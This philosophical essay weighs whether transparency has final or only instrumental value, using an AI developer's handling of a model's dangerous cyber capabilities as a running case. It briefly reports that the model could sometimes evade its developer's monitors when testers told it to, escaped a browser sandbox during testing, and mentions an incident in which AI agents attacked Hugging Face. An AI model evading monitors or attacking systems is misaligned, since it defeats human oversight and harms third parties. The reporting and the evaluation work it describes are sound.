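# Is transparency valuable in itself, or only as a means to accountability and knowledge?

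## What transparency is, and what it is to be valuable in itself

Transparency is the availability of information about an organisation or a system to people outside it, in a form they can use. Citizens ask it of governments, patients ask it of hospitals, and many people now ask it of the companies that build artificial intelligence. Many value transparency as a means to accountability, knowledge and better decisions. Others think it is good in itself, or that institutions owe it to people regardless of its effects. Another view is that transparency is part of what makes power legitimate. The choice between these positions matters most, if at all, when publishing information could do harm.

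OpenAI had to make a decision of that kind in 2026. On 1 September its *Path to Astra* (2026) announced that Astra, a model then close to release, had met the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in the company's Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities. A model meets that threshold if it can, without human help, find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working attacks on them, or if it can devise and carry out a novel attack on such targets given only a broad goal. In August OpenAI had said only that it could not rule out that Astra met the threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that no earlier model had reached it.

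The company then had to decide how much of the evidence to publish. It published Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, a benchmark of building attacks from known flaws. Because those flaws might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI also built a new test from 20 serious, more recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. During that test, the model found and used two previously unknown flaws. Experts also tested Astra against a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It broke out of the browser's sandbox and ran commands on the host machine, and in the operating system it turned an ordinary user's access into full control. OpenAI named neither product in the announcement and included no working attack. It said it was reporting the two new flaws to the software's maintainers.

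Access to those attacks would let outside experts check the verdict, but it would also let criminals use the attacks. The risk of criminal use is an information hazard, a risk of harm from the spread of true information. Without the attacks, readers have to take OpenAI's word that the test results justify the label "Critical".

This kind of work is a dangerous capability evaluation, a test of whether an AI model could help cause severe harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Astra's evaluation combined automated benchmarks with attempts by experts, and OpenAI compared the results with a threshold it had already written down. The test conditions affect what the results mean. OpenAI's published benchmark results describe Astra with the wider access that the company plans for defensive security work, but ordinary users get a more restricted version.

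A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model on its capabilities, tests, risks and safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out two days after the announcement. It covers training data, controls on the company's internal use of the model, resistance to "jailbreaks" (prompts designed to get round a model's refusals) and tests of whether the model keeps within its instructions. It includes unflattering findings. OpenAI reports that Astra controls its own written reasoning better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and that it could sometimes evade the company's monitors when testers told it to. OpenAI also revised the card after publication. On 9 September it added that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and on 22 September it corrected health results that a misconfigured test had distorted. A risk report, by contrast,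 is a periodic report in which a company argues how much risk its models pose and why. It need not accompany a release, and readers can judge its argument as well as its results.

### Transparency, disclosure and accountability

Disclosure is the act of releasing a particular piece of information. It can be public, as when OpenAI released the ExploitBench score, or restricted to chosen recipients, as when OpenAI reported the two new flaws to the maintainers.

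An organisation can disclose a great deal and remain opaque. Heald (2022), in *The Uses and Abuses of Transparency*, distinguishes nominal transparency, where an organisation complies with the rules but the information does not reach its audience, from effective transparency, which needs an audience able to find, understand and use the information. Organisations learn what the rules reward and become more skilled at reporting, so nominal transparency can keep rising while effective transparency falls. Heald calls the gap between the two a "transparency illusion". His example is the British government, which scores highly on international indices of fiscal openness but for decades kept the liabilities of public-private partnerships off its balance sheet. Because the definition of transparency includes the words "in a form they can use", it describes effective transparency.

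Heald also distinguishes openness about events, meaning results, from openness about process, which he divides into an organisation's procedures and its day-to-day operations. A university can publish its marking rules without trouble, but publishing each examiner's marks may push examiners towards mechanical questions that are easy to defend. For Astra, the benchmark scores are results and the definition of "Critical" is a procedure. The record of what each expert tried and what the model produced in reply is part of operations, and it contains the dangerous material.

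Accountability is a relation in which one party must explain its conduct to another, who can judge it and impose consequences. Transparency often supports accountability, but Meijer, 't Hart and Worthy (2015), in *Assessing Government Transparency*, warn against assuming this, and say that openness may even reduce accountability to box-ticking and one-way communication. The Astra announcement, for example, reports that the model refused 91.5 per cent of requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, against 59 per cent for its predecessor. A reader cannot make the company explain the remaining 8.5 per cent, or penalise it if the explanation is poor. A regulator who questions the company in private may be able to do both, which would provide accountability with little public transparency.

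Much of the philosophical literature on AI is instead about explaining automated decisions to the people they affect. The European Union's data protection regulation refers to a right to obtain such an explanation and to challenge the decision. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Value of Transparency*, Walmsley (2020) calls openness about a system's inner workings "functional" and openness between a system, its developers, its users and the media "outward". COMPAS, a program that several American states use to score how likely a prisoner is to reoffend, shows why the two need separate treatment. Its owner keeps the calculation as a trade secret but could publish it. When a system has learned its own rules from vast amounts of data, however, even its developers may be unable to say why it gave a particular answer. For such systems, Walmsley proposes contestability, a real chance to challenge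 the output, as a substitute for understanding it.

A prisoner with a high score has a decision to contest and perhaps a personal claim to reasons, whereas the ordinary reader of a system card has no such decision to contest. So even if judging someone by an unexplained score wrongs him, it does not follow, without further argument, that a company wrongs the public when it withholds part of a test. Walmsley also suggests that outward transparency may be straightforward to achieve. The Astra case supports him in one sense, since OpenAI could easily have posted everything, but the difficulty was in deciding whether it should.

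### Kinds of value

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value* (2002) introduces the traditional idea of intrinsic value through a chain of questions. Asked why it is good to help people in need, someone might answer that it is good for their needs to be met. Asked why that is good, they might answer that it brings them pleasure. Eventually the answers run out, and whatever comes last has intrinsic value and explains why the earlier things are good. For transparency, the chain might run from publishing a hospital's death rates to better choices by patients to longer lives. On a purely instrumental view, publication is good only because of something later in the chain.

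In *Two distinctions in goodness*, first published in 1983, Christine Korsgaard (1996) argues that philosophers have conflated the question of how we value a thing with the question of where its value comes from. A thing has final value if we value it as an end, for its own sake, and instrumental value if we value it for what it brings about. Its value is intrinsic if it comes from the thing's own properties and extrinsic if it comes from the thing's relations to something else. Langton (2007) paraphrases Korsgaard as saying that moral philosophy has got "into a mess" by missing this distinction.

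Korsgaard's best-known example is a beautifully enamelled frying pan. Its owner may value it for its own sake, but she would not if it had no use in a kitchen. Shelly Kagan's example is the pen Abraham Lincoln used to sign the Emancipation Proclamation. Its history, rather than its ink or nib, sets it apart. Rabinowicz and Rønnow-Rasmussen (1999) state the general claim in *A Distinction in Value*: "There are final values that are not intrinsic." One objection is that the value belongs to the fact that Lincoln signed with this pen, rather than to the pen itself. The relation to Lincoln would then be part of what we value, and that value would be intrinsic.

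Transparency is a relation between those who hold information and those who can get at it. If it is valuable for its own sake, that is because of how it connects people, much as with the pen. A defender of transparency therefore need not claim that an open archive would be valuable in a world without readers. Most writers on transparency, including Heald, call this kind of value "intrinsic", but "final" is the better word.

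Writers who call transparency valuable in itself often add that people have a right to it, without marking this as a separate claim. Hudson (2016), writing for Global Integrity, an organisation that works on open governance, summarises the "intrinsic" case as the view that open governance is a good thing in itself, on the grounds that people have a right to it regardless of its outcomes. Korsgaard separates the rightness of actions, policies and institutions from the goodness of objects, purposes and states of affairs, and applies her distinctions only to goodness. A borrower owes repayment even if the money would do more good elsewhere, and we can accept this without thinking that repayment is good for its own sake. Similarly, a government could owe its citizens an account of what it does even if openness had no final value.

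A thing can also have constitutive value, which is the value it has as a part of something valuable rather than as a cause of it. For example, following the rules is part of playing chess, so no other method could produce the same game without it. A stove, by contrast, only causes warmth. The blog post *Three (or Four) Distinctions in Goodness* (2009) allows for constitutive value by adding a question to Korsgaard's two, which is whether the thing is of ultimate concern or contributes value to some larger whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likewise mentions the relation of part to whole as a possible source of value that differs from the relation of means to end. Someone who claims that openness has constitutive value must show both that it is part of some whole and that the whole is worth having, since a person who sees no point in chess has no reason to care about its rules.

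None of these labels settles how much a thing matters. Suppose a woman snowed in with a sick child burns her grandfather's letters to keep the stove lit. She valued the letters for their own sake, and she is right to burn them. Firewood has only instrumental value, but that night a dry log would have been worth more than all the letters. Her attachment gave her a pro tanto reason to keep them, which is a reason that always counts for something but can be outweighed by other reasons.

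Someone who gives openness final value can therefore agree that OpenAI should not publish its working attacks, while someone who values openness only as a tool can demand far more publication than the company offered. Heald expects transparency to conflict with other values especially when people treat it as an instrumental value. But privacy and security conflict with transparency just as much when it is treated as a final value, so the trade-offs remain either way.

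### Two tests for final value

The Cambridge philosopher G. E. Moore proposed in 1903 that we consider which things we would judge good if they existed "in absolute isolation". He used this method against hedonists, who hold that only pleasure is good for its own sake. They would have to prefer a world containing only pleasure to one with slightly less pleasure but also knowledge, love and beauty, which Moore thought absurd.

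Moore's isolation test considers a thing apart from its relations to anything else, so it suits value that depends only on the thing's own properties. Lincoln's pen fails the test because its value depends on its history. Transparency can't even be assessed this way, because it doesn't exist without outsiders. A fairer test keeps transparency's relation to outsiders and removes only its effects. Suppose that two public agencies make the same decisions and the same mistakes, and that their citizens are equally content. One keeps its files open, though nobody happens to look at them, and the other keeps its files locked. If the open agency is better in some respect, its openness has more than instrumental value.

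Even this version gives unreliable results. Open files usually deter misconduct, so a reader who prefers the open agency may still be counting that deterrent effect, even though the example rules it out. People who do set aside every effect may still disagree, and the test can't settle which of them is right. It can also miss constitutive value if it removes the larger whole that transparency belongs to along with the effects, just as a single chess move looks pointless without the game.

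Another test is whether something is lost when people are justified in giving the thing up. After the storm, the woman has reason to regret the loss of the letters, but not of the log once it has served its purpose. To apply this test to openness, we have to suppose that secrecy served every further purpose at least as well. Juries deliberate in private, and Heald cites them among the cases in which privacy may improve a discussion. If private deliberation gives fairer verdicts and the public trusts them no less, a person who still finds something to regret in the secrecy is treating openness as more than a means.

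Regret is uncertain evidence, however, because it may come from habit or from a suspicion that the secrecy did some harm after all. Even well-founded regret does not show whether openness was a final good, something owed to people, or part of a larger good, since its absence would be regrettable in each case. The loss test can therefore count against the view that openness is only a means, but it cannot show which of the rival views is correct.

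To apply the test to the Astra case, we have to make some generous assumptions. We have to assume that a competent regulator has examined every attack the model built and confirmed the verdict, that the public knows what OpenAI is withholding and under what rule (second-order publicity), and that full publication would not have made anyone safer or improved any decision. Anyone who thinks the public has still gone without something it should have had believes that openness is more than a means. Those who think nothing is missing have not yet been given a reason to agree.

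## The view that transparency is only a means

Someone who thinks transparency is only a means has to say what it is a means to. Jeremy Bentham, the English utilitarian philosopher, gave the classic answer. In an essay on the conduct of legislatures, written around 1790, he listed the good effects of "publicity", his word for most of what we now call transparency. Members who know that the public is watching are more likely to do their duty. People have more confidence in laws when they have heard the arguments for them. Legislators find out what the governed want, voters choose with some knowledge of how their representatives have behaved, and someone outside the chamber may supply a fact that the members lack. Bentham even counted the public's amusement at the debates as a benefit.

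Everything on the list is an effect of publicity. Bentham was a hedonist, so he could justify publicity only by its effect on people's happiness. For the same reason, he allowed an assembly to meet in secret where publicity would help an enemy, injure innocent people needlessly or punish guilty people too harshly.

If transparency is valuable only for its effects, evidence about those effects can weaken the case for it. *Transparency* (Baume and Papadopoulos, 2018) traces the debate from Bentham's list of effects to present-day sceptics who want evidence for such claims, and field studies have since tested several of them. If legislators turned out to make more speeches and fewer compromises in front of cameras, a follower of Bentham would have less reason to want cameras.

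Heald defended the instrumental position in a 2006 chapter, *Transparency as an Instrumental Value*, and has restated it since. If transparency is a means to other objectives, the sensible question is how much of it serves them best. Heald plots government effectiveness against transparency. On an optimist's curve, a wholly secret government works badly, and performance improves with openness until over-exposure begins to do some damage. On a pessimist's curve, a secret government works fairly well, a little openness helps, and full openness leaves things worse than total secrecy would. Both curves peak between the extremes. Only a "super-optimist" thinks the damage from over-exposure never outweighs the gains.

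Someone who values openness for its own sake can accept either curve. Since the curves measure government's effectiveness, she might choose a point beyond the peak, accepting slightly less effective government in exchange for more openness. Someone who values openness only as a means to effective government has no reason to go past the peak.

Britain stopped requiring listed companies to report their finances every quarter after a government-commissioned review concluded that quarterly reports encouraged short-termism. In peace talks, negotiators who speak in public tend to say what their own side wants to hear, and any later concession looks like betrayal. In private they can admit what they really want and trade concessions. But a deal struck in private lacks legitimacy until the public has had a chance to ratify it, so it makes sense to bargain in private and then decide in the open. Heald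 thinks that openness about results and procedures matters most in a democracy, but is much more cautious about openness in day-to-day operations.

Aftergood (2019), in *Transparency vs. Good Government*, says that transparency "cannot be an end in itself". He had spent years pressing American agencies to release documents, but he had also seen politicians misuse demands for openness. The Environmental Protection Agency proposed to ignore research on hazardous materials unless the underlying data were fully public, which would have ruled out studies based on confidential medical records. President Trump and his allies demanded the name of a whistleblower whose identity the law protected. Meanwhile, millions of pages of declassified records sat unread in archives.

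These cases show that openness is sometimes harmful and sometimes has no effect. They do not show that it is only a means, since other reasons can also outweigh something valuable in itself. To support that stronger conclusion, Aftergood would need a case in which openness did no harm and still had no value. His closest example is the unread archives, but people disagree about whether their openness has value.

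### Disclosure and trust

In her 2002 BBC Reith Lectures, the British philosopher Onora O'Neill disputed Bentham's expectation that publicity would win people's confidence. She was concerned with well-placed trust, meaning trust in people and institutions that deserve it, because more trust is no improvement if liars receive it too. To place trust well, people need to be able to trace a claim to its source and check whether the source is honest and competent. Disclosure alone doesn't guarantee that they can. It makes information available, but people may not receive, understand or test it, and large amounts of unsorted material can leave them less certain than before.

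Disclosure also changes what people write. O'Neill observes, in a passage quoted in Nguyen's *Transparency is Surveillance* (2022), that head teachers and employers may write bland, uninformative references if they expect others to read them. The public then has more documents but fewer honest ones. O'Neill also worries that experts who must explain themselves in public will make up simpler reasons, because outsiders often can't follow their real ones. Nguyen thinks that O'Neill underestimates the harm, because experts may also begin to act on the simpler reasons. A museum curator who has to justify every purchase to auditors, for example, might give up on difficult work that only specialists can judge and buy whatever draws visitors.

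Better disclosure solves some of these problems. *Trust in scientific expertise and the varying demands of value transparency* distinguishes mere disclosure from information that the public can access, and both from added arrangements that let people criticise that information. It warns that each can backfire in its own way. Clear presentation and a capable audience would deal with the flood of unsorted material, but they wouldn't improve the reference, since the head teacher writes blandly because she expects people to read and understand it.

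If O'Neill is right, the amount of information an institution releases is a poor guide to how much good its openness does. This weakens the case for publishing more to build trust, but not the view that people should have the information whether or not it makes them more trusting.

Turilli and Floridi put the instrumental view in more general terms in *The ethics of information transparency* (2009). They treat transparency as a condition that can enable or impair ethical principles, rather than as an ethical principle itself. Some principles, such as accountability and informed consent, depend on information, while others, such as privacy and anonymity, restrict where it may go, so the same disclosure can help some principles and harm others. A hospital that published its patients' records would make its safety easier to check but would violate the patients' privacy. On this account, we need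 to know which principles an organisation's openness serves before we can praise it for being transparent.

However, some enabling conditions can't be replaced. A patient, for example, can't substitute something else for the information and still give informed consent. Openness here seems valuable as part of informed consent, not just as a means to it. The next argument works only if openness is one of several ways to bring something about.

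### The substitution argument

Suppose that openness about some matter really is only a means. It seems to follow that we should drop it whenever something else does the job better. The argument runs as follows:

1. Openness about the matter is valuable only because it helps to produce certain goods, such as accountability, knowledge and better decisions.
2. Some other arrangement would produce all of those goods at least as well.
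3. Therefore, choosing the other arrangement over openness loses nothing of value.
4. If the other arrangement also costs less or does less harm, we have reason to prefer it.

The argument is sound if its premises are true. But its first premise is the instrumental view itself, so the argument can show what people who hold that view must accept, but can't prove the view.

The second premise is harder to satisfy than it looks, because the substitute has to match every good that openness produces, including accidental ones. An official auditor may check a minister's finances more thoroughly than the public would. But a public register also lets a local journalist notice that the minister's brother-in-law owns the land under a new railway station, something the auditor had no reason to look for. The possibility of such a discovery may also deter misconduct. The comparison has to include these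 effects, though they are hard to measure.

Walmsley proposes contestability as a substitute of this kind, meaning that people can challenge an algorithm's decisions. He suggests giving a human reviewer the power to overrule the system, having developers ask users during design whether its decisions seem accurate and fair, and building systems that treat a successful challenge as an error and adjust. He admits that human review may be slow and may bring in the reviewer's own biases. But openness about how a system works lets people exploit what they learn, and contestability avoids this problem. For example, a job applicant who knows that a screening program favours certain universities can add those universities' names to a CV in invisible white text.

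Contestability falls short as a substitute in one respect, as Walmsley's own discussion shows. Bias against a group shows up in statistics, but it is hard to confirm in a single decision because the institution can usually find a plausible reason for that decision. When Julia Angwin and colleagues at ProPublica examined the COMPAS reoffending scores, they found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were almost twice as likely as white ones to have received a high-risk label. The journalists needed scores and outcomes for many people to find this, so no defendant could have discovered it by contesting his own score. Contestability may therefore replace openness about how a system works, but it relies on openness about the system's results. Walmsley, who wants developers to remain open about what their systems are for and what they can do, would presumably agree.

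Philosophers who work on medical AI have proposed a more ambitious substitute, justifiability. An algorithm is justifiable if it can help people understand why its decision is correct, whether or not the explanation matches how it reached the decision. For example, a hospital program might advise a patient against an operation partly because of her postcode, which happens to predict how well people recover at home. Learning that the program used her postcode would not tell her whether the advice was good. It would help her far more to hear that recovery takes six weeks, that she will not be able to climb stairs, and that she lives alone on the fourth floor.

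The philosophers who favour justifiability say that it serves all the usual purposes of algorithmic transparency at least as well as transparency does. It lets people judge whether a decision is fair, plan how to get a better one, challenge a bad one and decide whether to rely on the system. One objection is that reasonable justifications can hide unequal treatment. A bank's program might refuse Black applicants with credit scores below 720 but white applicants only if their scores are below 660. Either threshold would be reasonable if the bank applied it to everyone, so each refusal looks fine on its own. Defenders of justifiability reply that auditors should compare the stated reasons across many cases, which would expose the double standard without inspecting the program itself.

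This is a good reply, though it requires openness about the record of reasons, if not the program, because somebody outside the bank must be able to see that record. A person who cares only about results can accept this, but an applicant who asks why the bank refused her may not, if the bank gives her a good reason that played no part in the decision. Whether her complaint is legitimate depends again on the first premise of the case for justifiability, that fairness, planning, challenge and trust are the only reasons to want an algorithm's workings in the open. That premise omits the possibility that the bank owes her the truth.

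### Publishing evidence about AI risk

The instrumental view can also support demands for much more openness than institutions now provide. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, makes such a demand of AI companies and the outside groups that evaluate them, focusing on the risk that humanity loses control of AI systems. She works at METR, an organisation that tests AI models and investigates incidents, but writes in a personal capacity. After a series of incidents in 2026, people in the industry were discussing how outsiders could verify companies' safety claims. Cotra thinks this is premature, because the claims are mostly too vague to verify and researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine human control. The field lacks evidence, so she wants companies to publish much more of it and outside investigators to produce it.

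Her standard for those investigators is "evidence transparency", under which they should publish as much as they can of the evidence behind their conclusions. Readers would still have to trust that the investigators are not lying, but they could use the evidence to judge difficult scientific questions for themselves. This comes close to meeting O'Neill's complaint, since it gives readers evidence they can assess along with the verdict.

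The three benefits Cotra gives for evidence transparency are all effects. One is that it would create common knowledge between companies. Before the industry can agree on safety standards, each company needs to know what the others do in enough detail to try it on its own systems. Competitors find it legally and socially difficult to share such details privately, so they learn mostly from what others publish. Cotra reports that researchers at AI companies read one another's papers, system cards and risk reports for this purpose, but that these are seldom detailed enough to be as useful as they could be.

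Transparency would also let scientists outside the companies take part. They now know too little about what happens inside. They would bring different training and, more importantly, different incentives. A catastrophe would harm them as much as anyone, but they stand to gain much less than company employees from moving fast. Cotra expects that standards written with their help would strike a different balance between safety and speed.

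Finally, evidence transparency would let people judge the investigators. If an investigator reports only an overall verdict on a company, outsiders can't tell whether the investigation was rigorous or friendly. When investigators have to explain their evidence and methods, weak work is easier to spot, and a company gains less by hiring someone sympathetic.

The substitution argument is a fair test of this case, and Cotra partly applies it herself when she considers a private scheme for sharing evidence between companies. In theory the scheme could provide the common knowledge, though she says that people have tried this and found it very difficult. Even if it worked, it would leave out the independent scientists. A regulator with full access might do better on some counts, particularly if it employed good scientists and checked the evaluators' work. But the public would then need a way to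 judge the regulator, which is the same problem as judging the evaluators.

She accepts that evidence transparency will never be complete, because investigators have limited time and companies will want to remove trade secrets. METR's August 2026 report on the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, included a methods appendix but left out the investigators' prompts and code. Cotra still believes that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. She is assessing her own organisation's work, so readers have reason to be cautious. She also says little about the effect that worried O'Neill. Engineers who expect an investigator to quote their internal messages may write fewer of them, or duller ones. If that happened often, more openness could leave outsiders with worse evidence.

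### The case for a firm rule

Many people find the instrumental view too weak to protect openness. If transparency is worth only what it achieves, an official can argue for each document that releasing it would do more harm than good. A citizen who wants the document can't rebut this because she hasn't read it, and the official may have something to hide.

An instrumentalist can reply that these are good reasons not to decide case by case. Let *b* be the public benefit of releasing a document, *h* the public harm, and *e* the holder's embarrassment or lost income. Release is in the public interest whenever *b* is greater than *h*. A holder who also counts its own losses will release the document only when *b* is greater than *h* + *e*, so it will wrongly withhold any document for which *b* falls between *h* and *h* + *e*. When a document makes the holder look good, *e* is negative, and the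 holder may release it even though the public harm outweighs the benefit.

Suppose a ministry holds 100 documents. Publishing any of 80 of them would do one unit of net good, and publishing any of the other 20 would do two units of net harm. If the ministry decides for itself, it publishes 30 of the beneficial documents and withholds everything embarrassing, for a gain of 30. A rule that forces it to publish everything yields a gain of 80 minus 40, or 40. The rule releases 20 documents that should stay secret, but it still does more good than the ministry's judgement. If each harmful document did three units of harm instead of two, the rule would yield only 20, and leaving the decision to the ministry would be better.

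There is good evidence that people who keep secrets are poor judges of whether they should. For more than 25 years the British Treasury denied that it used public-private partnerships to keep liabilities off the government's balance sheet. In May 2018 the chief executive of the civil service told a parliamentary committee that this had been the key motivation. Heald also points to Volkswagen's emissions scandal and to sexual abuse in churches, broadcasters and international charities. He says insiders in these cases suppressed what they knew out of loyalty, indifference or fear of their superiors. Few of them can have weighed the public interest carefully. Notorious scandals are a skewed sample, since secrets that were rightly kept rarely make the news, but they show that such misjudgments can be very large and last for decades.

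When critics complained that publicity was a system of distrust, Bentham agreed that it was. He thought every good political institution rests on distrust, especially distrust of people with great power and great temptations to abuse it.

A firm rule should therefore take the decision away from the interested party as far as possible. It can specify in advance which kinds of document an institution must publish and when, so that officials can't bury bad results or leak good ones early. It should also require institutions to keep records. Heald reports that some British universities destroyed examination papers soon after the examiners had met, to frustrate freedom of information requests. A rule without exceptions would be reckless where a single release could do enormous harm, as with instructions for a weapon. In the ministry's case, an impartial person who sorted all 100 documents correctly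 would achieve a gain of 80, twice what the rule achieves. So the instrumental case for a rule also supports letting someone other than the holder of the documents decide on exceptions, provided that this person is competent and independent.

A standard philosophical objection to rules of this kind is that if we follow a rule for the sake of its results, it seems irrational to follow it when we know that breaking it would have better results. The instrumentalist can answer that officials who feel sure they have found an exception are relying on the same judgement that made the rule necessary. This answer works well against officials who merely feel sure, but the instrumentalist has to admit that someone who really does know should break the rule, unless the example would encourage others to break it with less reason.

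Evidence can also give an instrumentalist reason to revise the rule itself. If careful research found that a country's freedom of information law had not made government more honest, better informed or more trusted, an instrumentalist would have no reason to keep it. A citizen who claimed a right to read the files anyway would need a different argument.

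## The view that openness is good or owed in itself

A citizen who wants to read government files that will do her no practical good can defend her request in two ways. She can argue that an open government is better than a closed one even when openness changes nothing, or that she is entitled to see the files and a ministry that refuses her wrongs her.

Patrick Birkinshaw, a British scholar of public law, made the second kind of claim in *Transparency as a Human Right*, a chapter in the same 2006 book as Heald's defence of the instrumental view. He argued that access to information held by government is a human right. The Inter-American Court of Human Rights reached a similar position that year in *Claude Reyes v. Chile*. Chile's foreign investment committee had withheld some of the information an environmental campaigner had requested about a logging project. The court held that the American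 Convention on Human Rights protects a right to request information held by the state, and that people need not show a direct interest in it.

A right of this kind may still depend on the effects of openness in general, even though it does not depend on what each applicant does with the documents. The court appealed to the public's democratic control of government, an effect Bentham would have welcomed. A firm rule of release can be justified in the same way. The stronger claim is that people would keep their right to the files even if freedom of information achieved nothing overall.

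Treating openness as a right also has different implications from treating it as a good. If a patient tells her doctor that she would rather not hear her prognosis, he does not wrong her by keeping quiet. But if knowing the prognosis were good in itself, her life would still lack something good. The two views also differ on trade-offs. Suppose a ministry could persuade five other ministries to open their files by hiding one file from the woman it concerns. Someone who wants as much openness as possible would accept the bargain. The woman could object that opening other people's files doesn't change what this ministry owes her.

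Something can be valuable in itself without anyone being entitled to it. A fine building may be worth having for its own sake, but nobody has a right to have the city build it. So an argument that openness is good in itself needs a further step to show that anyone owes it.

### People kept ignorant of a risk

The case for a right to information is clearest when the information concerns a danger. In *Guerra v. Italy* (1998), forty residents of Manfredonia, who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory, complained to the European Court of Human Rights. An accident at the factory in 1976 had released arsenic compounds and put 150 people in hospital. The court found that Italy had violated the residents' right to respect for private and family life, because the authorities had not given them the information they needed to judge the risk of staying. It rejected a broader claim under freedom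 of expression, holding that this freedom did not oblige a state to collect and spread information on its own initiative.

The residents could have used the information to move away. To find out whether keeping people ignorant wrongs them in itself, we need a case in which they could have done nothing with the information. Suppose a ferry captain learns halfway across that the seal on the bow door is failing. The passengers can't help. The captain tells nobody, and the ferry docks safely. A month later the passengers read about it in a newspaper. Many of them are angry, and telling them that nobody got hurt would be a poor answer.

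An instrumentalist can explain much of this anger. The passengers might have telephoned their children if they had known the truth, and they would like to choose a safer company next time. If there was no telephone signal and the ferry has since been scrapped, some readers will think the passengers have no complaint left. Others will think the captain still owed the passengers the truth about what had happened to them.

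One argument for the second reaction is that anyone who exposes other people to a serious risk without their consent needs a justification that those people could examine. They can't examine it if they don't know about the risk. Concealing the risk is therefore a further wrong, on top of any wrong in imposing it, even if the justification is good.

One objection is that we constantly impose risks on strangers without informing them, as drivers do to pedestrians. But pedestrians already know about traffic and can argue about speed limits, whereas the argument applies to serious risks that only one party knows about. The argument's first premise is still open to dispute, because an instrumentalist will say that a justification only has to be good, and that people examine justifications to find the bad ones. Anyone who rejects that reply must hold that people are owed a justification as well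 as protection.

### Participation and self-direction

Most arguments for explaining AI systems' decisions appeal to benefits such as fairness, trust and accountability. Colaner (2022), in *Is explainable artificial intelligence intrinsically valuable?*, accepts that explanations bring these benefits but argues that they are also valuable in themselves, because unexplainable systems can dehumanise people. He argues from participation, knowledge and "actualization", and thinks each argument is convincing on its own. He also cites Kafka's *The Trial*, whose hero never learns what crime he is accused of.

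His general reason, that explanation prevents dehumanisation, seems to make explanation valuable only as a means. To avoid this conclusion, a defender has to say that deciding someone's future without explanation is one way of dehumanising her, rather than something that may lead to it. Each of the arguments can be read as an attempt to say what the person loses when she is given no explanation.

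A reconstruction of the argument from participation needs two premises:

1. People have a claim to take part in decisions that shape their lives, over and above any claim to a good outcome.
2. Nobody can take part in a decision whose grounds she has no way of learning.

An unexplained decision therefore shuts a person out even when it is correct. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young, whom Colaner cites, gives some support to the first premise. She defined domination as institutional conditions that prevent people from helping to determine their own actions or the conditions of those actions.

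A local council might use a program to assign a woman's disabled son to a different school. If the official can tell her only that the old school got a low score, she can't challenge the reasoning behind the decision. For example, she can't object that the program left out the hour-long bus ride, because she doesn't know whether it did.

But an explanation doesn't give her a say, because the council could explain its reasons clearly and then throw away her reply. This suggests that explanation is only a means to participation, and an insufficient one. The best response is that taking part in a decision consists partly in responding to the reasons for it, so understanding those reasons is part of participating. Explanation would then be valuable as part of participation, not only as a means to it. This value would depend on the other parts being present, since an explanation can't be part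 of participation if nobody will hear an appeal.

The argument from actualization concerns the development and use of a person's abilities. Its premises might run as follows:

1. A good human life includes exercising one's powers of reasoning and choice.
2. People can exercise those powers over the decisions that shape their lives only if they can understand how those decisions come about.

Systems that decide without explanation would then leave an important part of the person idle, however well they served her other interests.

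Vaassen (2022) develops a similar concern in more detail in *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*. On his account, a system is transparent to a person to the extent that she is in a position to grasp the causal explanations of its results. He understands causes in terms of intervention. If changing only a candidate's references would change her chance of getting a job, her references help explain why she didn't get it. A person who lacks such explanations therefore doesn't know how to change the result.

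Vaassen imagines GOV-1, a program that uses questionnaires to select people for all government jobs more reliably than any alternative. It could be fair, people could trust it, and a second procedure could check its decisions. Applicants would still not know whether another degree, a new language or more experience would improve their chances. Vaassen concludes that opacity can undermine people's autonomy, their ability to shape their lives according to their own goals, even when the system has no other fault.

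The substitution argument seems to threaten this view, but on Vaassen's definition of transparency it shows only that people can do without access to the program's code. A reliable career coach could tell the applicant to learn Spanish, and she would get the job knowing nothing else about the program. The coach would still have made GOV-1 a little more transparent to her, because she would know one thing that affects its decisions. Vaassen's argument supports a demand only for information that people can act on.

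Joshua Brand, a researcher at Télécom Paris, looks instead at the person who uses the system. Brand argues that an official who can't explain a program's recommendation can't justify following it, and so loses meaningful control of the decision. The argument concerns responsibility and dignity, but Brand describes the moral worth of explanation as instrumental.

The explanations may also be untrue. Robbins (2025), in *When is Explainable AI Useful?*, considers tools that use one algorithm to explain an individual output of another. SHAP, for example, assigns each input a number for its importance to the result. Robbins compares these explanations to translations from a language nobody can read. People use machine learning because they can't put the relevant patterns into words, so they have no independent way to check whether an explanation is accurate. He also reports an experiment in which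 SHAP explanations confused participants with advanced mathematical training and did not improve their classifications.

Robbins accepts that an unreliable explanation can still be useful to researchers. If an explanation suggests that a program for detecting skin cancer relies on an unfamiliar feature of moles, doctors can test whether the feature matters. But he thinks such explanations are worthless for ethical purposes. In Colaner's terms, a mother who argues against reasons the program never used has not taken part in the decision.

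This is a serious objection to giving people SHAP scores as a way of respecting them, but not to openness as such. Robbins thinks we should evaluate the considerations behind a decision, which we can do only if somebody makes them available. His objection also has less force against disclosing what people did, because the engineers who tested a model know which tests they ran and can report them without translating anything.

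### Knowledge and the duty of transparency

Colaner cites Aristotle, who began the *Metaphysics* by remarking that all people by nature desire to know, and his argument from knowledge may rest on this familiar thought. Decisions about whether someone goes to prison or gets a loan are an important part of his situation. If understanding one's own situation is worth having for its own sake, a system that leaves him ignorant of the grounds for those decisions deprives him of something good.

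If knowledge is the final good, however, transparency seems to be only a means to it. A locked archive and an open archive that nobody visits produce the same amount of knowledge, and a reader could also learn what is in the files from a leak. One can reply that some knowledge requires openness. If a trustworthy regulator tells me that a medicine is safe, I may know that it is, but I won't understand why unless I can see the evidence. Openness is then much harder to replace, but it is still a means to knowledge.

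A better reply is that being able to find out is valuable in itself, even if knowing is not. A woman who has never read her medical file, but could, has a freedom she would lack if the hospital kept it locked. That freedom consists in having usable information available, which is transparency itself. People who value it apart from its use will accept this reply, but others will say that an unused ability is worth having only because someone might use it.

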